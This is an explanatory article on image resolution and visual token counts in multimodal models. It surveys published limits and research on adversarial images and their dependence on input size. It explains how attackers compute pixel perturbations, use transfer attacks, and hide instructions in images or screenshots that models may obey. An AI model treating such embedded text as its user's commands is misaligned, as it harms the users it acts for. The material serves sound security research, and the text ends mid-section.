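# Image resolution, visual token counts and the vulnerability of multimodal AI models

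## How models read images, and how image sizes grew

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, extract figures from scanned invoices and, increasingly, operate a computer from screenshots. Early models of the current design shrank every image to a square of about 224 pixels a side before processing it. Many models of 2026 accept a whole screenshot at several megapixels. Larger images may make models less secure. Image-recognition networks have long misread pictures with small changes computed to mislead them, and a model that can read the text in a picture may also follow it as an instruction. Whether larger images make either problem measurably worse depends partly on how models process an image and on what exactly has grown.

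### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length. For text, each vector represents a token, which is a word or part of a word. An image must be converted into the same form. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a template that most current models share. A vision encoder turns the pixels into vectors, a connector adapts those vectors to the language model, and the language model processes them together with the text.

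The encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches, small squares of pixels that it treats as single units. Patches are commonly 14, 16 or 32 pixels a side. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch contains 196 pixels with three color values apiece, or 588 numbers, which the encoder converts into one vector. Its later layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch containing half a letter also reflects the patch with the other half.

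The next component, the connector, was a single matrix in the first LLaVA, an open model released in April 2023. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model, gives the step as H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and W is a matrix learned in training. Each vector in the result, H, is a visual token with the same length as the vectors that stand for words. The language model therefore receives 256 visual tokens in one sequence with the user's question.

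For a square image with sides of S pixels and patches with sides of P pixels, the number of visual tokens is

$$N = (S/P)^2$$

At 336 pixels the grid is 24 by 24, and the count rises to 576 tokens. The side of the image is 50% longer, but the number of tokens has more than doubled. Because the count grows with the square of the side length, a large screenshot takes thousands of tokens.

An image can lose detail both before and after encoding. Before encoding, software may shrink the image. Reducing a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 224 replaces about 17 pixels in each row with one, and no encoder can recover letters that this step has averaged away. After encoding, many later models merge each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which can also lose detail because the language model gets a quarter as many vectors.

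Resolution and token count can therefore change separately. LLaVA (2024) varied one design choice at a time in ablation tests of May 2024 and found that raising the resolution improved performance more effectively than raising the number of tokens. It recommended larger images combined with pooling, which merges neighboring vectors into fewer. The distinction also matters for security, because an attacker alters pixels, which reach the language model only as tokens.

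### From 224 pixels to 4K

The small square came from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI published in 2021. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts to predict which text belonged to which image. ViT-L/14, the CLIP vision transformer with the smallest patches, used 14-pixel patches. OpenAI trained it for one more pass through the data at 336 pixels, and that version performed best. LLaVA adopted ViT-L/14 as its encoder. The original LLaVA encoded images at 224 pixels into 256 tokens, according to *ERASE* (2026), a study of redundant visual tokens.

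LLaVA-1.5 moved to the 336-pixel version of CLIP in October 2023. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that this change alone raised the score on GQA, a test of short answers about images, from 50.3 to 51.4, but lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended visual conversation, from 30.8 to 30.3. This was a small gain at best, and 336 pixels was the largest image size available in the open CLIP encoders. An encoder learns a code for each position in its grid, so to use a larger grid, developers usually have to stretch those codes and retrain the encoder on a large set of captioned images.

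Liu and colleagues avoided the retraining by cutting a larger image into pieces of the size the encoder already accepted. Their experimental LLaVA-1.5-HD encoded each piece separately, joined the results, and added a shrunken copy of the whole image to give the language model the overall scene. This method, called tiling, became the standard way around the encoder's size limit. The next release, LLaVA-NeXT of January 2024, tiled images of up to 672 by 672 pixels, or 336 by 1,344 for long and narrow ones. *LLaVA-NeXT* (LLaVA, 2024) describes this as four times the pixels of LLaVA-1.5. If the four tiles and the shrunken copy each keep their 576 tokens, one image takes 2,880 tokens.

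InternVL 1.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several partners, went much further in April 2024. It uses tiles of 448 by 448 pixels (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*). Each tile yields a grid of 32 by 32 patches, which the model merges in groups of four, leaving 256 visual tokens per tile. The software compares the image's proportions with 35 permitted grids, picks the closest and resizes the image to fit. For example, an image of 800 by 1,300 pixels is resized to 896 by 1,344 and split into six tiles. Together with the shrunken copy, these produce seven times 256, or 1,792, tokens. The developers trained the model on up to 12 tiles and found that it could handle 40 in use without further training, so an image can take from 256 to 10,496 tokens.

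In the same month, *InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD* (2024) reported that comparable models accepted images of at most roughly 1,500 by 1,500 pixels, and introduced a model that accepted 3,840 by 1,600. Performance kept improving as resolution increased to that size, with no sign of levelling off.

In *Qwen2-VL*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) on Alibaba's Qwen team replaced tiles with an encoder that accepts images of different sizes directly and produces a different number of tokens for each. Each token represents a merged two-by-two block of 14-pixel patches, so the number of tokens grows with the image's area. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of energy use, reports 73 tokens for a 224-pixel square, slightly more than the 64 that merging alone would produce, and over 1,000 for an 896-pixel square.

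A larger image affects tiling and variable grids very differently. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 InternVL and QwenVL models on four sets of high-resolution questions, resizing the images to preset sizes between 224 pixels and 8K. The QwenVL models received between about 37 and 15,000 visual tokens. For InternVL, going from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged on 70.2 percent of the questions, because the software chooses the grid mainly by the image's proportions and enlarges a small image to fill it. Giving InternVL larger versions of a picture therefore mostly tests the effect of sharpness, while giving them to QwenVL changes both sharpness and token count. Any study of resolution and vulnerability faces the same difficulty in separating these two effects.

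### The limits of Claude, GPT and Gemini

Makers of commercial models disclose little about their encoders, but they do publish size limits, because customers pay by the token. The developer guide to Claude, Anthropic's *Vision*, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token. An image costs

$$\lceil \text{width}/28 \rceil \times \lceil \text{height}/28 \rceil$$

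tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two tiers of models have different resolution caps, a cap being the largest image that a model processes without shrinking it first. On the standard tier, the long edge may have at most 1,568 pixels and the image may take at most 1,568 tokens. From Claude 4.7 on, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens.

A screenshot from a 4K monitor, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, exceeds both caps. On the standard tier the software reduces it to 1,456 by 819 pixels, or 52 by 30 patches, which makes 1,560 tokens. The token limit sets this size, because at the full permitted width of 1,568 pixels the image would need 1,792 tokens. On the high-resolution tier the same screenshot becomes 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, or 92 by 52 patches, and uses all 4,784 tokens allowed.

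That second version has about 3.73 million pixels. A 224-pixel square has 50,176, so the newer Claude models take in about 74 times as many. The number of tokens has grown only about 19 times, from 256 in the first LLaVA to 4,784, because each Claude token covers four times the area of a 14-pixel patch. Even the high-resolution tier still shrinks the screenshot, keeping only 45 percent of its original pixels. Anthropic makes an exception for screenshots that a developer's software returns to the toolsets for computer and browser use. The system rejects these if they are too large, and the developer has to resize them first.

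OpenAI has raised its limits further. Under the older rule for GPT-4o, which OpenAI's current guide still lists, the company fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square, reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels, and charges 170 tokens for each 512-pixel tile plus a base of 85. The 4K screenshot shrinks to 1,365 by 768 pixels and comes to 1,105 tokens. For later models, it counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead. GPT-5.5 accepts up to 10,000 patches and 6,000 pixels a side at its most detailed setting. GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions by default, up to 65,535 pixels a side, and rejects images of more than 30,000 patches, or about 30 megapixels. The 4K screenshot therefore enters GPT-6 Astra at full size, as 8,160 patches. OpenAI multiplies the patch count by 1.2 for billing, so the customer pays for 9,792 tokens.

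These documented limits can also change while a model is in use. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Images and vision* lists a budget of 1,536 patches for GPT-5.2, while the current version lists 6,144. OpenAI either changed how the model handles images or corrected the guide. The date of an experiment may therefore matter as much as the name of the model to anyone comparing attack studies.

Google instead lets the developer choose a token budget regardless of the image's dimensions. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists about 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, with 1,120 as the default. Google Cloud's API reference, *Vertex AI V1 API*, lists much lower levels of 64 and 256 tokens. Google's open Gemma models also use preset budgets. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of how models read tables, reports five for Gemma 4, from 64 to 1,089 tokens.

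Token counts are therefore a poor way to compare how much models from different developers see. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read long texts in image form, calculates the counts for an image of 896 by 896 pixels. InternVL3.5 splits the image into four tiles and adds the shrunken copy, for a total of 1,280 tokens. GPT-5 first reduces the image to 768 by 768 pixels and uses 630 tokens. Anthropic's formula gives 1,024.

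| Model | Method | Largest image | Visual tokens per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (April 2023) | Fixed size | 224 × 224 | 256 | *ERASE* |
| LLaVA-1.5 (October 2023) | Fixed size | 336 × 336 | 576 | Liu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT (January 2024) | Tiling | 672 × 672 or 336 × 1,344 | Up to about 2,880 | LLaVA |
| InternVL 1.5 (April 2024) | Tiling | 40 tiles of 448 × 448 | 256 to 10,496 | Chen and colleagues |
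| Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL (2025) | Variable grid | Tested up to 8K | About 37 to 15,000 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Tiling | Short side 768 | 85, plus 170 per tile | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Patch count | 6,000 a side and 10,000 patches | Up to 12,000 billed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Patch count | 65,535 a side and 30,000 patches | Up to 36,000 billed | OpenAI |
| Claude, standard tier | Patch count | Long edge 1,568 | Up to 1,568 | Anthropic |
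| Claude 4.7 and later (from April 2026) | Patch count | Long edge 2,576 | Up to 4,784 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 | Chosen budget | Not stated | 280 to 2,240 | Google |

### Why makers wanted larger images

Image sizes grew first because models needed to read documents. If software shrinks a page of fifty lines to a height of 336 pixels, each line gets fewer than seven pixels, including spacing, which is about the limit of legibility. Chen and colleagues blamed small, fixed input sizes for the weak results of open models on documents and on images with unusual proportions. Their tiled model outscored OpenAI's GPT-4V on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents (90.9 percent to 88.4), and on ChartQA, a test on charts (83.8 percent to 78.5).

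However, they had changed more than the resolution. About 41 percent of the model's pre-training data was material for reading text in images. The LLaVA-NeXT release likewise quadrupled the pixels and added documents and charts to the training data. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, rose from 61.3 to 67.1, but those figures don't show how much of the gain came from sharper images. Larger images and better reading arrived together, so if a newer model proves easier to attack, either change might be the reason.

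Computer use is the more recent reason. An agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions, often works from screenshots and has to locate the right button or field in each one. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out that a single location error can cause an agent to stall and fail the task. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the first model with the higher cap, it listed agents reading dense screenshots and extracting data from complex diagrams among the model's intended uses. OpenAI recommends its original-size setting for computer use, small objects and text recognition, and Google suggests its highest token budget for computer use.

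More image detail does not improve performance on every task. For ordinary PDF documents, Google finds that quality usually stops improving at 560 tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested each question across all image and language model sizes, and accuracy averaged below 20 percent on 30.7 percent of the questions. On most kinds of text-reading question, however, error falls close to zero in their fitted curves once both the model and the token count are large enough. Larger models and higher token counts therefore improve reading, the ability that an attacker who hides text in a picture depends on.

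### Two threats and how researchers measure them

An adversarial image is an image that an attacker has altered by small, computed pixel changes so that a model misreads it. To a person it looks the same as the original, or nearly so. The model may describe a dog as a truck, or give an answer that the attacker chose in advance. For a chosen answer t, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that solves

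$$\min_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Here f is the model, L measures how far its output is from t, and i runs over all the color values in the image. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. It is often set to 8/255, which lets each color value change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent of the range. The budget makes studies comparable, since an attacker who could change the image without limit could make almost any model misread it. Some studies instead limit the total change or confine it to one area of the image, so their results can't be compared directly with those under a per-pixel limit.

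The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate which way to push each pixel. Open models such as LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen-VL can be attacked this way. The weights of Claude, GPT and Gemini are secret, so outsiders mostly rely on transfer attacks, in which they compute the change on open models, called surrogates, and then try the finished image on the target. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), a study of attacks on CLIP that carry over between models, lists more than fifty open encoders that could serve as surrogates, most of them variants of CLIP with patches of 14, 16 or 32 pixels. Most vision-language models also use CLIP-type encoders, so a flaw in one encoder may turn up in another. White-box results show that a weakness exists, but transfer results are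 closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product.

Studies usually measure both by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion of success. One study may count an attack as successful if the model's description of a picture contains a single word the attacker wanted, and another only if an agent completes a purchase that its user never asked for. A rate of 80 percent in the first study and 10 percent in the second would not show that one model is weaker than the other. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the criterion, the images and the budget stay the same and only the model or the resolution changes.

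A hidden instruction is text placed in an image so that a model reads it, and may obey it, while a person overlooks it. The text might be pale gray on white, very small, or in the corner of an agent's screenshot of a web page. It is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which material the model was only supposed to process contains commands, and the model treats them as if they came from its user. In a variant called an image-scaling attack, the text appears only after software shrinks the image. Most hidden instructions have no perturbation budget, and researchers describe them by the size, contrast and position of the text.

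An adversarial image makes the model misperceive the picture, whereas a model may perceive a picture correctly and still fail by following an instruction hidden in it. A sharper encoder could therefore change a model's vulnerability to one of these threats without affecting the other, or make it less vulnerable to one and more vulnerable to the other.

### Three positions

There are three competing views on whether larger images have made models easier to attack. The first is that they have, because every additional pixel gives an attacker a few more values to alter. The second is that resolution itself is not the cause, and that models differ in vulnerability because of what changed alongside it, such as the encoder, its training and its patch size. The third is that the danger comes from what models can now read, since an instruction that would have been a blur to a 224-pixel model is legible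 to later ones.

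## The case that more pixels make adversarial images easier

Under a per-pixel perturbation budget, an attacker may change every color value slightly, so a larger image gives them more small changes to combine. Theory and experiments on image classifiers suggest that this makes attacks easier, although the theory rests on assumptions that often don't hold for real images and trained networks.

### How small changes add up

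The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each color value by a weight and adds up the results. If the total, called the score, is above zero, the classifier labels the picture a dog, and otherwise a truck. An attacker with a budget of ε does best to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. With n color values and weights w, this raises the score by

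$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. They used this argument to design a fast attack that computes the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each color value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. People can still read digits altered that much. Against GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the label of an example picture.

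How fast the sum grows with image size depends on the weights. If their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) stays at 1 and they all have about the same magnitude, each weight is about 1/√n, and n of them add up to √n. A 224-pixel square has 150,528 color values, so a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 12. A screenshot of 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, the size that the newer Claude models can take in, has 11.2 million color values, so the same budget can shift the score by about 105, or 8.6 times as much.

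Extra pixels don't make random noise more effective, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Its typical effect on the score is ε times the length of the weight vector, or about 0.03 at either size. An attacker has an advantage over random noise because they choose the direction of every change, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues originally gave a steeper rule, in which the shift grows in proportion to n rather than its square root. That rule holds only if the average weight stays the same size as the image grows. In practice, developers start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs, to keep its output in a stable range, so the square root is the more realistic rate.

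*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a rival explanation, described the linear account as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's main assumption, which implies that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region, within which the network's output changes linearly. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the output bends more often on the way to the adversarial image than in a random direction. This rules out the linear account in its exact form, but small changes can still add up along a bent path, so the result leaves open whether vulnerability grows with image size.

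### Gradients in deep networks

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the argument to deep networks by replacing the weights with the gradient. If L is the network's loss, a measure of its error, then a small budget ε can raise it by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

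They proved that before any training, this sum grows as √n for a broad class of networks. It grows because of how developers usually choose the starting weights. They draw them at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers. For a neuron connected to every pixel, the typical weight is then about 1/√n. The weights would have to shrink as 1/n to keep the neuron equally robust at every image size, but weights that small would make the signal die out in a deep network and make training impossible. Adding layers creates more paths from each pixel to the output, but the scaling of the weights compensates exactly, so the arrangement of the layers hardly matters.

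The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. It assumes that weights in different layers are independent, which is no longer true after training. It does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that vision transformers use throughout. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the theory to other kinds of units. It proves that in an untrained, fully connected network with random weights, one step along the gradient produces an adversarial example with a probability that approaches one as the number of input values grows.

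Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested trained networks. They enlarged the 32-pixel photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying each pixel. They then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images did not depend on size, but the gradient sum still grew as √n, and the networks became easier to attack. Since copying pixels adds no information, the larger pictures differed only in having more values for an attacker to change. They found much the same dependence on size when they shrank 256-pixel photographs instead. Training on adversarial images weakened the effect of size.

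They observed that, during training, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on unseen images, with the gap widening as √n. Away from its training images, a network may return toward the gradients it started with, which may explain why a result about untrained networks still holds after training.

Very small images can also be easy to attack. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized pictures from CIFAR-10 and two sets of digits and attacked networks trained at each size. Robustness generally fell as the pictures grew, but under most attacks it was also poor for the smallest ones. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also dropped at the smallest sizes, so they suspected that the networks had overfitted, learning details of the training pictures that did not carry over to new ones.

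### A proof that some attacks are unavoidable

If networks are vulnerable because of how developers train them, better training might fix the problem. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, looked for limits that would apply to any classifier. They treated an image with n color values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides this cube into one region per class.

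Their theorem makes two main assumptions about a class c. Its region fills at most half of the cube, and its images have a probability density that never exceeds some number U. If the images spread evenly through the cube, U is 1, and the more tightly they cluster, the larger it becomes. Now pick a random image of the class. The theorem gives a minimum for the probability that the classifier either mislabels the image already or will do so after some change of Euclidean length ε or less:

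$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The exponent matches the proof, not the printed theorem, which contains a misprint. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected the misprint.

In a high-dimensional cube, a set that fills at least half of the cube covers nearly all of it when extended a short distance in every direction. The proof applies this property to everything outside the region of class c, which fills at least half of the cube. Very little of the region is therefore more than ε from its edge, so few images can lie that far inside it unless they cluster tightly.

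If images are evenly spread and ε is 1, the formula gives at least 99.3 percent. A change of length 1 equals changing 65,025 color values by one brightness step each. That is 43 percent of the values in a 224-pixel square, but only 0.6 percent of those in the large Claude image. If real images met the formula's assumptions, attacks on large images would need almost no visible change.

The guarantee is much weaker for the usual per-pixel budgets. With 8/255 in place of ε, the formula gives a negative number, which is of no use to a defender. Shafahi and colleagues also pointed out that the limit might not apply to tightly clustered images, and concluded from a thought experiment with enlarged digits that the distribution of the images matters more than their dimension.

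Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the clustering in three sets of pictures. They drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images varied most, and calculated its volume. This requires more images than color values, so they shrank the pictures to between 32 and 96 pixels a side and added altered copies until each class had at least 30,000. They expressed the volume as

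$$V = e^{-\lambda n}$$

where a larger λ means tighter clustering. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. Larger pictures therefore filled a vanishing share of the cube, and the density limit U grew so fast that it overwhelmed the rest of the formula. At 96 pixels, the theorem would guarantee an adversarial image only for a mean squared change of about 0.93, when turning a black picture completely white is a change of 1. Successful attacks in their experiments typically needed between a millionth and a ten-thousandth. Whatever makes real networks so easy to attack, this theorem does not explain it.

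### The gap between pixels and content

Because the images cluster tightly, training provides no examples from nearly all of the cube, and an attacker can look for weaknesses there. A classifier could therefore be vulnerable even if images of different classes lie far apart. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) studied this possibility in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* by comparing the number of color values with the images' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary.

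They proved that for a two-layer network and data in well-separated clusters, the per-pixel change sufficient for an attack falls toward zero as the gap between the two numbers grows, provided the change points away from the realistic images. The Euclidean length of such a change levels off at a constant, but the attacker can spread it more and more thinly over the pixels. This result depends on images not filling much of the cube, whereas the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues requires them to fill much of it.

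Haldar and colleagues added a gray border to images of handwritten digits. The border contained no useful information, but networks trained on the larger images were easier to attack. The researchers also trained networks to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the number of color values rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks were about 99 percent accurate at all three sizes, but under attack they were less accurate on larger images.

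In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found the same gap in CLIP, LLaVA's original encoder. They adjusted random noise until CLIP matched it to a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it typically matches real photographs to simple descriptions. At 224 pixels, the resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs varied in about 20. The set of matching images was as large for a line of random letters as for a meaningful description.

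If the images that a network accepts as a bedroom extend in almost every direction, any picture of something else is probably close to one of them. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified shape in 3,072 dimensions. Its squared distance from a random point was about 500 when it extended in only a few dimensions and about 50 when it extended in all of them. Across 18 networks, those whose accepted images varied in fewer dimensions were also harder to attack. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it compares networks rather than image sizes. For CLIP, the accepted images occupied 86 percent of the dimensions when the researchers controlled only a 32-pixel picture and about 90 percent at 224 pixels, so the share hardly depended on size.

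### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' main experiment is the most extensive test of image size so far. They shrank large originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Earlier comparisons often set small pictures of digits against large photographs, so the content changed along with the size. Others enlarged small pictures artificially. The new experiment used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 pictures by ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator.

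For each set and size, they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP. They trained each kind once without protection and once with each of three defenses (training on adversarial images, compressing the input as a JPEG and removing noise from the input). This made 192 networks. The attacker had full access to each network and searched for the smallest change to each correctly classified image that would alter the label the network gave it. The researchers then recorded the mean squared change that was enough for 90 percent of the images.

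The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the network hardest to attack at each size. The last column compares an attack that forces a chosen label with one that accepts any wrong label.

| Pictures | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 | Cost of a chosen label, 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 3.8 to 2.3 times |
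| Food | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 | 5.6-fold | 3.6 to 2.6 times |
| AI-generated images | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22-fold | 3.5 to 3.9 times |

The hardest network to attack was not always the same one, so the figures show the best result a defender could get by choosing among 16 options at each size. Even the best option withstood less change with every increase in size. On the food and AI-generated pictures, all 32 combinations of network and defense withstood less change at 400 pixels than at 64. Some declined far more than the best ones did. On the AI-generated pictures, fooling an unprotected ResNet-50 took about 130 times less change at 400 pixels than at 64. The effect was largest on these pictures, perhaps because the clues that identify a generator are already faint.

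Mean squared change exaggerates the difference that a person might see. On the food pictures, the typical change per color value fell by a factor of 2.4, from 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9. The linear argument with fixed-length weights implies that the Euclidean length of the necessary change stays constant as images grow. The mean squared change would then have fallen 39-fold, the same factor by which the number of pixels rose. For the best networks it fell less, so the total length increased, by a factor of 1.3 on the AI-generated pictures and 2.6 on the food pictures. A study that allowed the same total length at every size would have found these larger images safer. The average change per pixel is probably the fairer measure, since it keeps the strength of the noise constant relative to the picture, but the conclusion depends on that choice.

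However, networks generally classified larger images more accurately without an attack, so under very weak attacks they could still classify more of the larger images correctly than the smaller ones.

An attacker often wants a particular answer, not just any mistake. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that forcing a chosen label takes more change to the image than causing any mistake, but that this extra change, in relative terms, vanishes as the number of color values grows. Like the theorem it extends, the proof has the weakness of assuming a bounded density. It also assumes that every class fills at least some fixed share of the cube. The measurements mostly agree with the result. On the seeds and the food, the relative extra change shrank as the images grew, even for the label that was hardest to force. On the AI-generated images, the ratio between the two changes first fell to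 2.3 and then rose to 3.9, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of measuring such tiny changes. The absolute change needed to force a chosen label fell in all three sets, by a factor of 7 to 27.

The researchers do not claim to know why image size matters. The cause could be high-dimensional geometry, the way real images cluster, the design of deep networks, or a combination.

### From small classifiers to vision-language models

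Applying these results to current models is a large extrapolation. The networks in these experiments chose from short lists of labels, and the largest images were 400 pixels on each side. The large Claude image has 23 times as many pixels. All the attacks were also white-box.

On the food pictures, the change needed to attack the unprotected CLIP classifier fell from 3.99 millionths at 64 pixels to 0.61 millionths at 400, a 6.5-fold drop similar to that of the best networks. A larger encoder input cannot explain this drop, because the software resized every picture to 224 pixels before CLIP received it. The attacker's finer control may explain part of it. Each change to a 64-pixel picture spreads over several pixels when the software enlarges it, whereas a larger picture allows more detailed patterns. But finer control can't be the whole explanation, because the change needed nearly halved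 again between 256 and 400 pixels, when both versions had more detail than CLIP could receive.

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of finer control. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a vision transformer with a fixed input of 384 pixels a side. The model had to tell the kinds of pictures it was trained on apart from similar kinds it was not. The originals were 32 pixels a side, and the software enlarged them to fit. Without an attack, the model scored 97.98 percent on a scale where 50 percent is chance. With a budget of 1/255, altering the small originals reduced the score to 93.11 percent, while altering the enlarged versions reduced it to 41.33 percent, worse than chance. Both attacks used the same model, pictures and budget, but the second controlled 144 times as many values. Fort attacked no more than 128 pictures,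 but the difference is too large to dismiss as noise.

Finer control contributes less than the original claim suggests, but it is still a reason to think larger images carry more risk. If software shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker has only about 50,000 pixels to work with, however large the original upload. Raising the resolution cap to several megapixels lets through a far more detailed pattern. But a higher cap helps an attacker who controls only a small icon on a web page much less than one who can submit the entire image.

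It is harder to predict whether a vision-language model becomes 8.6 times as sensitive, because the calculation assumes that effects from all over the image add up in one score. A transformer combines information from different patches through attention, which takes a weighted average. If the weights stayed fixed, small changes in different patches would be averaged rather than added, so their total effect would not grow with the number of patches. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a related effect in convolutional networks, where averaging neighboring values reduced the gradients. But an attacker's changes can also alter the attention weights, and a larger image contains more patches to which the attacker can redirect attention.

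## The case that resolution by itself is not the cause

An image can have more pixels without containing more information. If those extra pixels do not help an attacker, any difference in vulnerability between models must come from how developers designed and trained them. A theorem about enlarged handwritten digits supports this view. The evidence from vision-language models is more limited, and some of it contradicts this view.

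### A digit at twice the size

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the images in MNIST, a standard set of grayscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. To a person, the digits look the same, only larger. With b = 2, each image measures 56 by 56 pixels, so an attacker can alter 3,136 values instead of 784.

They proved that enlarging the pictures does not change how robust the best possible classifier can be, as long as the limit on the attacker's changes grows with the picture. Suppose that, for every classifier of the small digits, there is a probability of at least p that some change of Euclidean length ε or less would alter the label it gives a random digit. Then the same is true of every classifier of the enlarged digits, with bε in place of ε. The converse also holds.

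The factor b comes from the definition of Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With b = 2, a change of 0.1 to one pixel of the small digit becomes a change of 0.1 to each of four pixels of the large one. The sum of the squares rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so the length doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

The theorem holds because a classifier built for one size can also classify images of the other size if software resizes them first. A classifier of large digits can label small ones after software enlarges them. Any change of length ε that fools this combination becomes, after enlargement, a change of length bε that fools the original classifier. In the other direction, a classifier of small digits can label large ones after software averages each block into one pixel. Averaging removes any fine pattern an attacker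 adds within the blocks. It also divides the length of any change by at least b, so if fooling the original classifier takes a change of length ε, fooling the combination takes one of at least bε. Averaging cannot increase the largest change to any single pixel.

This defense loses no information from enlarged digits because they have no detail inside the blocks. Screenshots do have such detail, and a model that averaged it away could not read small print. The theorem therefore shows that pixel count alone adds no unavoidable vulnerability, but not that a model can use fine detail without giving an attacker something to exploit.

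The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier, not the one that ordinary training produces. Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinarily trained classifiers became far easier to fool as the digit images grew, and they attributed this to the training. Classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial images, behaved as the theorem predicts. Each time the image's side doubled, from 28 to 56 and then to 112 pixels, the Euclidean length of the change they could withstand also doubled, so the change per pixel stayed the same.

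They also compared the 56-pixel digits with the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. Both sets have ten classes and almost the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072), but the photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. This supports their view that the distribution of the images matters more than the number of values in each. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found larger photographs easier to attack, consider the digit experiment too simple to be conclusive.

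### How the choice of measure creates an effect

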